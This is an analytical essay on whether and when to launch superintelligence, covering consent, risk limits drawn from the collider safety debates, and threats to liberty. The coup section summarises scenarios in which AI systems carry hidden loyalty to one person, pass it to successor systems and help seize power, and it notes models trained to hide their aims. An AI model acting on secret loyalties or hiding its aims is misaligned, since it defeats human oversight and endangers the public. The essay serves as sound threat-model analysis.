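A patient's consent is valid only if she understands the danger and is free to refuse. Hardly anyone could meet the first condition for superintelligence, since experts' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. Many people don't know that there is anything to consent to. PauseAI quotes Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as saying that he had met nobody at an AI company who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1 per cent, and that it was important for people to know that "lives are being risked". Nor could anyone opt out after a launch, as a patient usually can before an operation.

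What people would agree to if they thought clearly is no substitute for their actual consent when they can be asked. Bostrom's models come close to relying on this kind of hypothetical consent, because they work out which gamble would give people the longest or best lives. Doctors presume consent when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, but most of humanity can be asked. Haggstrom guessed that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk. If a calculation showed that people ought to accept 19 per cent, that would not mean they had consented.

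Collective consent is more realistic. Voters accept traffic laws and power stations through their governments, and the decision binds those who voted against it. But no existing government could consent for everyone. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave the other 96 per cent exposed to a risk they had no say in. Children and future generations can't vote at all. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent everyone, though many of the governments signing it would be unelected.

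### Who gets the gains

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would bear her share of the risk, so they conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that governments should consider arranging payment for people whom others endanger, especially where nobody could compensate them after the harm, such as when it would kill them.

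Developers could not pay people in advance for risks this large. If a life is worth $10 million, as in Jones's work, fair payment for a 10 per cent chance of death is about $1 million, or some 12 years of American GDP per head. Paying all Americans would take about $340 trillion. Developers could offer only a claim on future wealth, which would be worthless if the launch failed. Bostrom and colleagues caution that making innovators pay for the risks they create, without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments and leave incentives worse than before.

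If a launch succeeded, sharing the gains could cost little. Bostrom and colleagues describe an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. If one country became rich enough to end world poverty with 0.1 per cent of its GDP, it would matter enormously that it gave at least that much, but little whether it gave 10 per cent instead. They also suggest agreeing to share before anyone knows who will build superintelligence. At that stage the agreement would work like insurance, because most people would prefer a guaranteed portion to a small chance of owning everything.

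How people share the gains matters because the average can rise even when most people lose. Suppose everyone has 40 years left, and a successful launch would give the richest fifth 100 years and everybody else 45. The average after success is 56 years. With a 20 per cent risk that everyone dies, the expected average is 44.8, so a launch looks worthwhile. But the richest fifth would have an expected 80 years, while everybody else would have 36, four fewer than without a launch. If the gains were shared equally, everyone would have an expected 44.8 years. Sharing can therefore make the gamble fair, but the girl in Azerbaijan would still have had no say in it.

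### Asking for public consent

The best-known demand for consent is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The Institute, an American charity that campaigns on AI risk, published it on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

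The signatories have little else in common. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Pope's AI adviser, and Prince Harry. Daron Acemoglu, whose model of cautious adoption was discussed earlier, also signed. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director. In the Institute's poll of Americans, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

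The heads of the leading companies did not sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted the absence of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the White House adviser David Sacks. Elon Musk was also missing, although he had signed the Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused, but Altman and Amodei had both signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, which did not call for a halt.

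Amodei did sign a weaker request, "Pacing the Frontier". The July 2026 petition, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to help develop the tools for slowing AI if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Altman did not sign the petition, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, though he said the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Unlike the Statement, the petition would not make a launch depend on public permission.

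The Statement's supporters disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text supports both readings, because it would prohibit development now but allow it later if certain conditions are met. It gives no date and no test for whether those conditions have been met. It also doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, or specify which public has to agree or how large a majority counts as "strong".

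Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked this vagueness. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that Ball could not see how research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. He feared that enforcing the ban would require a global body with unchecked power. Oddly, he said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence for ever. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to enforce. He is right, but the difficulty of enforcing a ban counts against particular methods of enforcement more than against asking for permission.

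One of thezvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. The reader is probably right, but the objection is weaker than it sounds because few earlier technologies came with warnings from their own makers that they might kill everyone. thezvi, who signed, doesn't demand proof of safety, which he thinks is impossible, but wants the risk to be "far lower" than it is now.

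If companies won the public's agreement with a sales pitch, it would not be much like a patient's informed consent, particularly if the pitch left out the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work), or people would be angry and stop it. This is one man's recollection.

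### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Scientists have faced the possibility of endangering everyone before. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb could start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction, but they recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

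Accounts of this episode often cite a figure of three in a million. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Kent wrote that he could not find any calculation behind the figure. The Los Alamos report contains no probability. In 2000 Kent contacted Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

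Three in a million is not a useful estimate of the danger, but it may be the risk that Compton thought acceptable in a world war, since he never corrected the interview, published in 1959. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone equaled about 7,000 expected deaths. Nobody outside a secret project had a say in whether to take the risk. According to Kent, the interview caused no controversy when it appeared.

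### The collider disputes

A more public argument began in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract an ordinary nucleus, fuse with it and grow, then attract another. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) writes that this chain reaction would reduce the Earth to a ball about 100 metres across, which would then explode.

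Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. Their report, *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*, dismissed the dangers of black holes and of a collapse of empty space with what it called "simple, convincing arguments", and gave strangelets more attention. According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the panel declared a strangelet catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory and saw no reason for delay. One of the four, Frank Wilczek, later won a Nobel Prize and, 26 years after the report, signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

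The panel also offered evidence that didn't depend entirely on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, producing collisions somewhat like RHIC's, without destroying it. A group of physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a similar argument from the number of exploding stars. Such evidence can set an upper limit on the risk, because a greater danger would probably have left visible damage, but it can't measure the risk itself. The CERN group's main limit was 1 in 50 million for RHIC's planned ten years. After revision, the Brookhaven panel's limits ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were.

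Kent multiplied these limits by the world's population, then six billion. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to 120 deaths on average, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is equivalent to 60,000. (The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* gives 134 for the CERN limit, using a later population.) Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public through an ordinary radiation leak. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd". Kent thought it elementary, and his argument is hard to fault if the limit is the only reassurance available.

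Kent also found outright mistakes. The CERN group wrote that its limit made RHIC safe for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as that limit allowed, one catastrophe would be expected over that period, which is 50 million ten-year runs, and the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. The Brookhaven physicists' first version said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it, but he knew of no attempt to seek fresh approval for the machine.

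Kent accepted that RHIC posed no risk if physicists understood the theory correctly, but he asked how much anyone should risk on their being right. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that scientists normally ignore an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being true. But when the idea is that an experiment will destroy the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error in the safety argument is alarming.

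Richard Posner, an American judge, compared the collider's benefits and risk in dollars in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Parson's review gives the figures. Posner valued six billion deaths at $50,000 each and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave a loss of $600 trillion. He put the yearly risk at 1 in 10 million. Over ten years, discounted at 3 per cent, the expected loss was about $500 million. He estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting this risk, so including it gave a net loss of $100 million.

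Small changes reverse this result. Parson notes that with the CERN group's limit, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider is worth running. Parson is also unconvinced by Posner's decision to cut the value of a life a hundredfold because the probability was so small. A normal value would raise the $500 million to at least $20 billion, and the collider would then be indefensible even if its benefits were several times larger. The Harvard Crimson found physicists who rejected the exercise altogether because they considered the risk to be effectively zero. Accounts also differ on the period covered by the Brookhaven panel's middle limit of 1 in 500,000, which Parson gives as a yearly figure but Kent and the Crimson give for all ten years.

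CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a larger machine, raised the same fears. Kent reports that the CERN group considered its own limits inadequate for the LHC's heavy-ion experiment and recommended further study. Opponents later went to court. Johnson (2009) examines the difficulties for judges, including that the usual cost-benefit formula is little help when specialists dispute a tiny probability and the harm is the end of the world. Both colliders have since run for years without disaster, as nearly all physicists expected, but the same would almost certainly have happened even if the risk had been one in a million.

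Kent's complaint about procedure applies to AI more directly than his figures do. Brookhaven chose the people who assessed its machine, and they were physicists, not specialists in public risk. Johnson adds that CERN also had a stake, since a delay at Brookhaven could have affected CERN's programme. Kent wanted society to agree in advance on an acceptable limit for risk, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help check it. The affair also shows a weakness in the Statement's demand for scientific consensus. Physicists broadly agreed that RHIC was safe, yet the published case for its safety contained basic errors about risk.

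### How small a risk is small enough

Kent tried to derive a risk limit from existing policy. By his account, British rules for nuclear waste required operators to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed below 1 in 100,000, and to continue reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the most a society will accept is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing five people, then allowing the same average number of deaths per year from an event that would kill six billion gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

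Counting future generations, a step Kent calls controversial, makes the limit stricter still. He supposes that ten billion people at a time, each living a century, could occupy the Earth for another billion years. That is 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population, and counting them lowers the limit to 1 in 10²² a year.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser rule, the "asteroid test", under which people could accept an artificial danger if it was less likely than an asteroid strike big enough to wipe out humanity. Such a strike might happen about once in a billion years. Kent was unconvinced, because living with an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding another that people could avoid.

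The next table compares these limits with the AI figures from earlier sections and converts each into an average number of deaths, using today's population of about eight billion.

| Limit or estimate | Chance of killing everyone | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, with future generations | 1 in 10²² a year | far below one |
| Kent, from nuclear waste policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | far below one |
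| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 8 |
| CERN group's main limit for RHIC | 1 in 50 million over ten years | 160 |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| British limit for one person near nuclear waste, applied to everyone | 1 in 100,000 a year | 80,000 |
| Jones's cutoff for 10 per cent growth, gamma of 2 | 4.9% | 390 million |
| AI Impacts median | 10%, including disempowerment | up to 800 million |
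| Bostrom's launch threshold, safety improving 10 per cent a year | 19% | 1.5 billion |

The gap between the collider limits and the AI cutoffs is too wide for any dispute over details to close. But the rows contain different kinds of numbers. The CERN figure is an upper limit on a danger that theory ruled out, while the AI Impacts median summarizes personal judgements about something nobody has built. Unlike Kent's limits, the cutoffs of Jones and Bostrom also account for benefits.

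Kent's strictest figures depend on how he scales the nuclear rules, which protect each person near a site. If society applied the same protection to everyone on Earth, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year, because each person's chance of dying in an extinction equals the chance that one happens. Kent reaches 1 in 10¹⁵ by capping total expected deaths instead, which makes the limit stricter as the population grows. A contractualist who compares complaints one by one might prefer the looser figure, which is still 10,000 times lower than the survey median.

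### People who die without superintelligence

One reply is that nobody consented to old age or cancer either, so if a launch could prevent most deaths, refusing to launch also decides people's fate without asking them. Kent answered a version of this argument when writing about the risk from particle colliders. Everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, he wrote, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that they were going to die anyway.

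That is a good answer for a collider, which wasn't expected to save lives, but it is weaker against superintelligence, whose supporters hope it will reduce those natural deaths. Their reply does show that a refusal has victims, and that people who oppose a launch can't treat the present death rate as harmless, but it doesn't show that a company may decide for everyone. If everyone in a town had the same illness, their surgeon would have an excellent reason to ask them all before operating.

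### Too many vetoes

Critics also say that a right to refuse would forbid almost every policy. New roads and power stations endanger people who object to them, and a rule of unanimity would let one person stop them all. The same rule would stop a ban on superintelligence, since some people who are ill and have little to lose would vote against the ban. This objection refutes the demand for consent from every person on Earth.

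This reply does not refute Hansson, who lets other considerations override the right, or the Statement, which calls for public support but not unanimity. Against them, it only raises the question of what kind of collective decision would be good enough. Supporters of a ban can add that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed later. That is true for humanity as a whole, but reversal would come too late for those who die while the ban is in force.

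### What a strict limit leaves out

Kent partly concedes the complaint that his limits ignore benefits. RHIC might have led in some unforeseeable way to a discovery that saved many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 1 in 10¹⁵. He insists only that benefits can at most justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible. Some people told him that strict limits would make normal life impossible, but he doubts this and wants to see specific examples before giving up the limits.

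This reply is a serious objection to any fixed limit that ignores what people might gain. If superintelligence could end most disease, it would be strange to hold it to the same standard as a physics experiment. The reply also partly meets Hansson's test. If success meant 1,400 years of life for everyone, a launch at a 19 per cent risk would raise a 20-year-old's expected remaining life from 60 years to about 1,130, and nearly everyone else's would rise too. Someone who accepted those figures, and trusted the developers to share the treatments, could no longer say that a launch sacrificed some people for others.

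A person could still object that nobody had asked her. She might care more about her children's future than about living to a thousand, or she might not believe the figures. Patients are likewise allowed to refuse an operation for reasons their surgeon thinks foolish.

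## Loss of liberty from building superintelligence and from stopping it

Most of the models so far assume that a launch leads to either a long life or extinction. But a launch could also leave everyone alive under a ruler they can never remove, or in a world that machines run without them. Stopping superintelligence also puts liberty at risk, because somebody would have to enforce the ban, perhaps forever.

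### Rulers who need nobody

Dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies, and enough workers to keep the country running. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what would happen if machines could replace all of these people. One person could then seize power, even in an established democracy, without persuading anyone to help.

The simplest way to seize power would be to demand loyalty openly. A head of state who commands the armed forces could insist that military robots obey him, and in the rush of a crisis people might not settle what the robots should do if his orders were illegal. The head of an AI company could instead work in secret, telling his AI workforce to build hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass it on to their successors, until machines secretly loyal to him were running the army's drones.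 Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though Forethought considers today's deception basic and easy to detect. A few people might also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons or hack into other people's weapons. They would not have to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

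Ordinary dictatorships often end when the ruler dies or his supporters turn on him. A ruler with obedient AI systems could replace even the people who helped him take power, and could leave those systems to pursue his aims indefinitely after his death. If his country was far ahead in AI, he might also come to control other countries.

Making AI obedient does not remove this danger. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the main question is how much power a system gives its user or itself. An obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it served Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. Because a tyrant needs machines that obey him, safety research could lower the chance of extinction while raising the chance of tyranny.

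Forethought thinks early precautions could make the risk of a coup very low. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that nobody commands enough of it to seize power. Forethought admits that a determined leader might remove some of these protections before attempting a coup. Sharing the most capable systems among several groups would also make a coup harder, but it would give more people access to dangerous tools.

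A government could use AI to control people without staging a coup. It could track everyone's movements and messages, and identify the organisers of a protest before it began. The limits on such uses are already in dispute. Persuasion's interview with Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, about a clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War over restrictions on the use of AI covered mass domestic surveillance.

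### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to workers, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. In South Korea and Taiwan, this helped to turn autocracies into democracies within two generations.

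If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what voters wanted. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies hand decisions to AI when their rivals do, and governments fear falling behind other countries. The change might look good at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

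They expect something similar in culture. Many people might come to rely on AI for news, advice and friendship. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that machines could spread could survive without healthy human followers.

The obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone a generous income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the state for income, and the state would hardly need their work. If it later cut the payments or canceled an election, they couldn't put much pressure on it by going on strike.

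Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be rich and still vote, but they have little influence over what happens. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal in the surrounding countries even though some of their artists now have better tools and larger audiences than ever. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so many people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. This could eventually lead to human extinction.

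The closest existing examples are states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments become less answerable when they don't need their citizens' taxes. The evidence is mixed. Norway has remained a democracy despite having a great deal of oil, but it was already one when it found the oil. Even the most autocratic oil state needs human soldiers and police, so these examples may understate how much less answerable AI could make governments.

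In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in this story hardly fight back and that all of its feedback loops make matters worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the approach of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The campaign for a prohibition described in the previous section may be an early sign of such conflict.

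He is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they worry that it will fail. Whether it does depends largely on when it starts. A general strike works while employers need workers, and an army may refuse to shoot while it consists of people. Once machines have replaced workers and soldiers, public anger may achieve very little. People could also lose their liberty directly if a frightened government took emergency powers to suppress the conflict.

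### What enforcing a ban could cost

Bostrom considers what it would take to contain a very dangerous invention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published seven years before his paper on when to launch superintelligence. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To keep the method secret, a government would have to close physics departments, and the expelled students would start guessing why. After someone destroyed a few cities, the government might confiscate glass and batteries, send police into homes and pay informers.

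He concludes that protecting the world from every invention of this kind would require constant surveillance and a global authority strong enough to deal with states that refused to cooperate. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around their neck. AI examines the recordings and alerts an officer if anything looks suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global GDP.

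Bostrom does not recommend building the surveillance system. He offers his analysis as one reason for stronger policing and global government. He says he has mostly left out the reasons against them, but those he mentions are serious. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and people who knew everything was on record might stop saying anything unusual. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way to live.

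How much liberty a ban on superintelligence would take away depends on what it covered. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Governments could police the infrastructure by inspecting factories and data centres. Policing research would be much more intrusive, because algorithms are ideas that people can work on at home. Officials might have to monitor private conversations for banned research and decide which papers scientists could publish.

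Governments might introduce such measures in a hurry. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency, but quotes a warning that it would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. Forethought adds that a head of state could most easily bring in AI loyal to himself during a crisis, with little oversight.

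A ban might also allow one official project to continue under guard. Forethought describes a fictional project of this kind, set up by the American government in 2030. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these systems build secret loyalty to him into the machines they supply to the army. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. A state monopoly would remove careless competitors, but whoever ran it would be very well placed to seize power. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI unless necessary to reduce other risks.

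Ball's earlier Arena essay, *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, makes a milder argument than his warning about an unchecked global body. He says that heavy regulation would hold back law-abiding people and delay the benefits of AI, while criminals would ignore the rules. He would rather create new institutions for a world with powerful AI than build an economy around "preemptive safety", though he agrees that some guardrails will be necessary.

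The point about criminals is a good argument against rules on how people use AI. It is a weaker argument against limits on building superintelligence if building it takes an enormous data centre, which a gang would find very hard to hide. Ball doesn't trust concentrated private power either. In an interview with Wiblin, he worried about "power imbalances" if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion each. He also asks in the essay whether people want machines to "watch over" them at all, which is a difficult question for anyone who promises that superintelligence will look after everyone.

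### How narrow the controls could be

Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody would have to wear a camera. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have any, even though governments have never watched everyone on Earth. This is partly because a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom agrees that limiting access to materials works well when they are scarce and fails when they are as common as glass. For biology, he suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anyone own a machine that makes it.

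At present, advanced AI is more like uranium than glass, because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and data centres with very large power supplies. Inspectors could count the chips and check what the largest data centres were doing without reading anybody's email. Like nuclear inspectors, they would intrude on a small number of companies.

Inspection gets harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips required. Suppose superintelligence would take 100,000 chips today and researchers halved that number every year. After ten years it would take about 100, and inspectors would have to search small offices as well as giant data centres. Bostrom similarly thinks governments should discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bombs easier to build. They could also refuse to fund AI research without arresting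 people who did it anyway. That would slow progress but probably wouldn't stop it.

So a ban might restrict liberty very little for some years and much more later. That favours a limited pause over a permanent ban, at least for people whose main concern is liberty. Nuclear controls are only a partly reassuring example, because they stopped most countries from getting the bomb, but nine have it. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, controls would have to stop anyone from building one.

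### Three outcomes instead of two

Liberty can enter the break-even calculation as a third outcome. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone and d the chance that it leaves people alive but permanently unfree. V₀ is still the value of not launching and V₁ the value of success, while V₍d₎ is the value of an unfree life. A launch is better than never launching when

(1 − p − d) × V₁ + d × V₍d₎ > V₀

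The person from the first section has 40 years left without superintelligence and 60 if a launch goes well. Suppose an unfree life after a launch is worth 15 good years, and the risk of extinction is 5 per cent. If the chance of lasting unfreedom is 20 per cent, a launch is worth 0.75 × 60 + 0.2 × 15, or 48 years, which is better than 40. If the chance is 40 per cent, a launch is worth only 39 years. Launching and not launching are equally good when the chance is about 38 per cent.

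The table also gives the expected value of a launch if success would bring the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes. Every case uses a 5 per cent risk of extinction and 40 years for not launching.

| Chance of lasting unfreedom | Success worth 60, unfree life worth 15 | Success worth 1,400, unfree life worth 15 | Success worth 1,400, unfree life worth −1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
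| 20% | 48 | 1,053 | 770 |
| 40% | 39 | 776 | 210 |
| 60% | 30 | 499 | −350 |

If a launch could give people 1,400 years of life, a 40 per cent chance of tyranny hardly matters unless unfree life is very much worse than death. At that chance, a launch is a bad choice only if unfree life is worth less than −1,825 years. The last column assumes that people live for 1,400 years under a tyranny and that each year is as bad as a free year is good. The launch then fails the test once the chance of tyranny rises above 46 per cent.

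The calculation also shows that safety research achieves little if it only makes machines obey a tyrant. If research lowers the extinction risk by 20 percentage points and the chance of freedom rises by the same amount, a launch gains 12 years in the 60-year case. It gains only 3 years if the chance of tyranny rises instead.

V₀ should include the loss of liberty from a ban. If inspections made life 1 per cent worse, the 40 years would fall to 39.6, and the highest acceptable chance of tyranny after a launch would rise only from 38 to 39 per cent. But if enforcing the ban had a one-in-five chance of producing a permanent police state, in which the 40 years were worth only 10, V₀ would fall to 34 and the acceptable chance of tyranny would rise to 51 per cent. Whether a launch passes the test can therefore depend on whether narrow controls are enough to enforce a ban.

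Nobody has a reliable figure for d. The 25 per cent estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey covers only two large democracies sliding into authoritarianism, a much smaller change than permanent tyranny over everyone, and countries have often recovered from such slides. Some of the danger also exists without a launch, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if AI improves only gradually.

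Superintelligence might also make more people free. Ball's essay describes Dario Amodei's hope that a lead in AI would let democracies secure "an eternal 1991", a lasting victory for liberal government. Such a victory would raise V₁ for people who now live under dictatorships. Ball asks how China would react to an open plan for American supremacy, and whether the attempt might start a war.

### Whether longer life can pay for lost liberty

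In this calculation, enough extra life can make up for any loss of liberty. Some philosophers think that is a mistake. John Rawls held that a just society may not trade away basic liberties for economic gains. Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what people may do to each other, rather than goods to add up alongside wealth and health.

One result of the calculation supports them. Suppose a tyrant shares the new medicine, so that everyone lives 1,400 years, but each year is only a quarter as good as a free one. That life is worth 350 free years, almost nine times the 40 that people have without superintelligence. A launch certain to end in permanent tyranny would therefore count as a great success. Even if each unfree year were worth only 3 per cent of a free one, life under the tyrant would be worth 42 free years, still slightly more than 40.

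Some people would accept that bargain for themselves. A cancer patient in a free country might well move to a dictatorship if it had the only cure, and few people would blame her. But she would be choosing only for herself, like Bostrom's heart patient, and she could go home afterwards. If a launch ended in tyranny, perhaps nobody could ever get their liberty back.

The view that no benefit can justify any chance of lasting unfreedom forbids launching superintelligence, but it also forbids a ban, since enforcing one might lead to a police state. Even carrying on as before has some chance of ending in tyranny. A supporter could answer that people should choose whichever option has the lowest chance of tyranny. Taken literally, that would favour a 50 per cent risk of extinction over a 1 per cent risk of dictatorship, because there can be no tyranny once everyone is dead.

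The rule makes more sense if death also counts as a loss of liberty. A launch is then acceptable only if the combined risk of extinction and tyranny, p + d, is smaller than the chance that a ban would end liberty. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent and the risk of tyranny is 20 per cent, a ban would have to be more than 25 per cent likely to cause a lasting loss of liberty for a launch to be acceptable. The rule gives no weight to longer life, so even a promised lifespan of 1,400 years can't compensate for a loss of liberty.

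This version is strict but possible to follow, and it too has a drawback. Suppose a launch had a 5 per cent chance of ending in extinction or tyranny, and a ban had a 4 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. The rule would choose the ban, and each person would give up about 1,290 expected years of life to avoid one percentage point of risk. That choice would be hard to defend to someone who was dying. Giving liberty a very large but finite weight avoids this result, though people would then have to agree on the weight. Someone who has always lived under a dictatorship, and has little liberty to lose, might well choose a different weight from someone who has always been free.

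## Whether the benefits would arrive and whether they require superintelligence

Most of the cutoffs so far assume that the promised benefits will follow if a launch doesn't end in disaster. Someone who would accept some risk of death or tyranny for 1,400 years of life still has to ask how likely those years are and whether there is a safer way to get them. Medicine is the best place to look for answers, because the case for accepting high risk depends mostly on longer life and because AI companies now have some medical results.

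### A century of medicine in ten years

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It is about what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make progress that would otherwise take human biologists 50 to 100 years. As McCarty recounts in *Levers for Biological Progress*, he expects this to include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei adds that, with luck, today's children may be able to live as long as they want.

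His AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than software that analyses other people's data. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, many of them tools for measuring or altering living things precisely, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. If AI made such discoveries ten times as fast, it would make 50 to 100 years' worth of them in five to ten years.

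This works only if a shortage of talent is holding the discoveries back, and Amodei gives several reasons to think it is. The same few researchers make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Small projects that nobody took seriously have often succeeded where well-funded ones didn't. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a million virtual biologists could pursue many of them at once. He limits his estimate to a tenfold speed-up because experiments take time and rarely work first time, and he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

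He admits that clinical trials are slow, but attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting such a small effect takes a huge study. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks that if AI designed drugs with effects that large, each could go from start to finish in about a year.

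Amodei calls all this guesswork. Even if his guess is right, a century of ordinary medical progress falls well short of the end of ageing that Bostrom assumes. If that progress doubled average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the risk cutoff would be 50 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if remaining life rose to 1,400 years.

### What intelligence can't hurry

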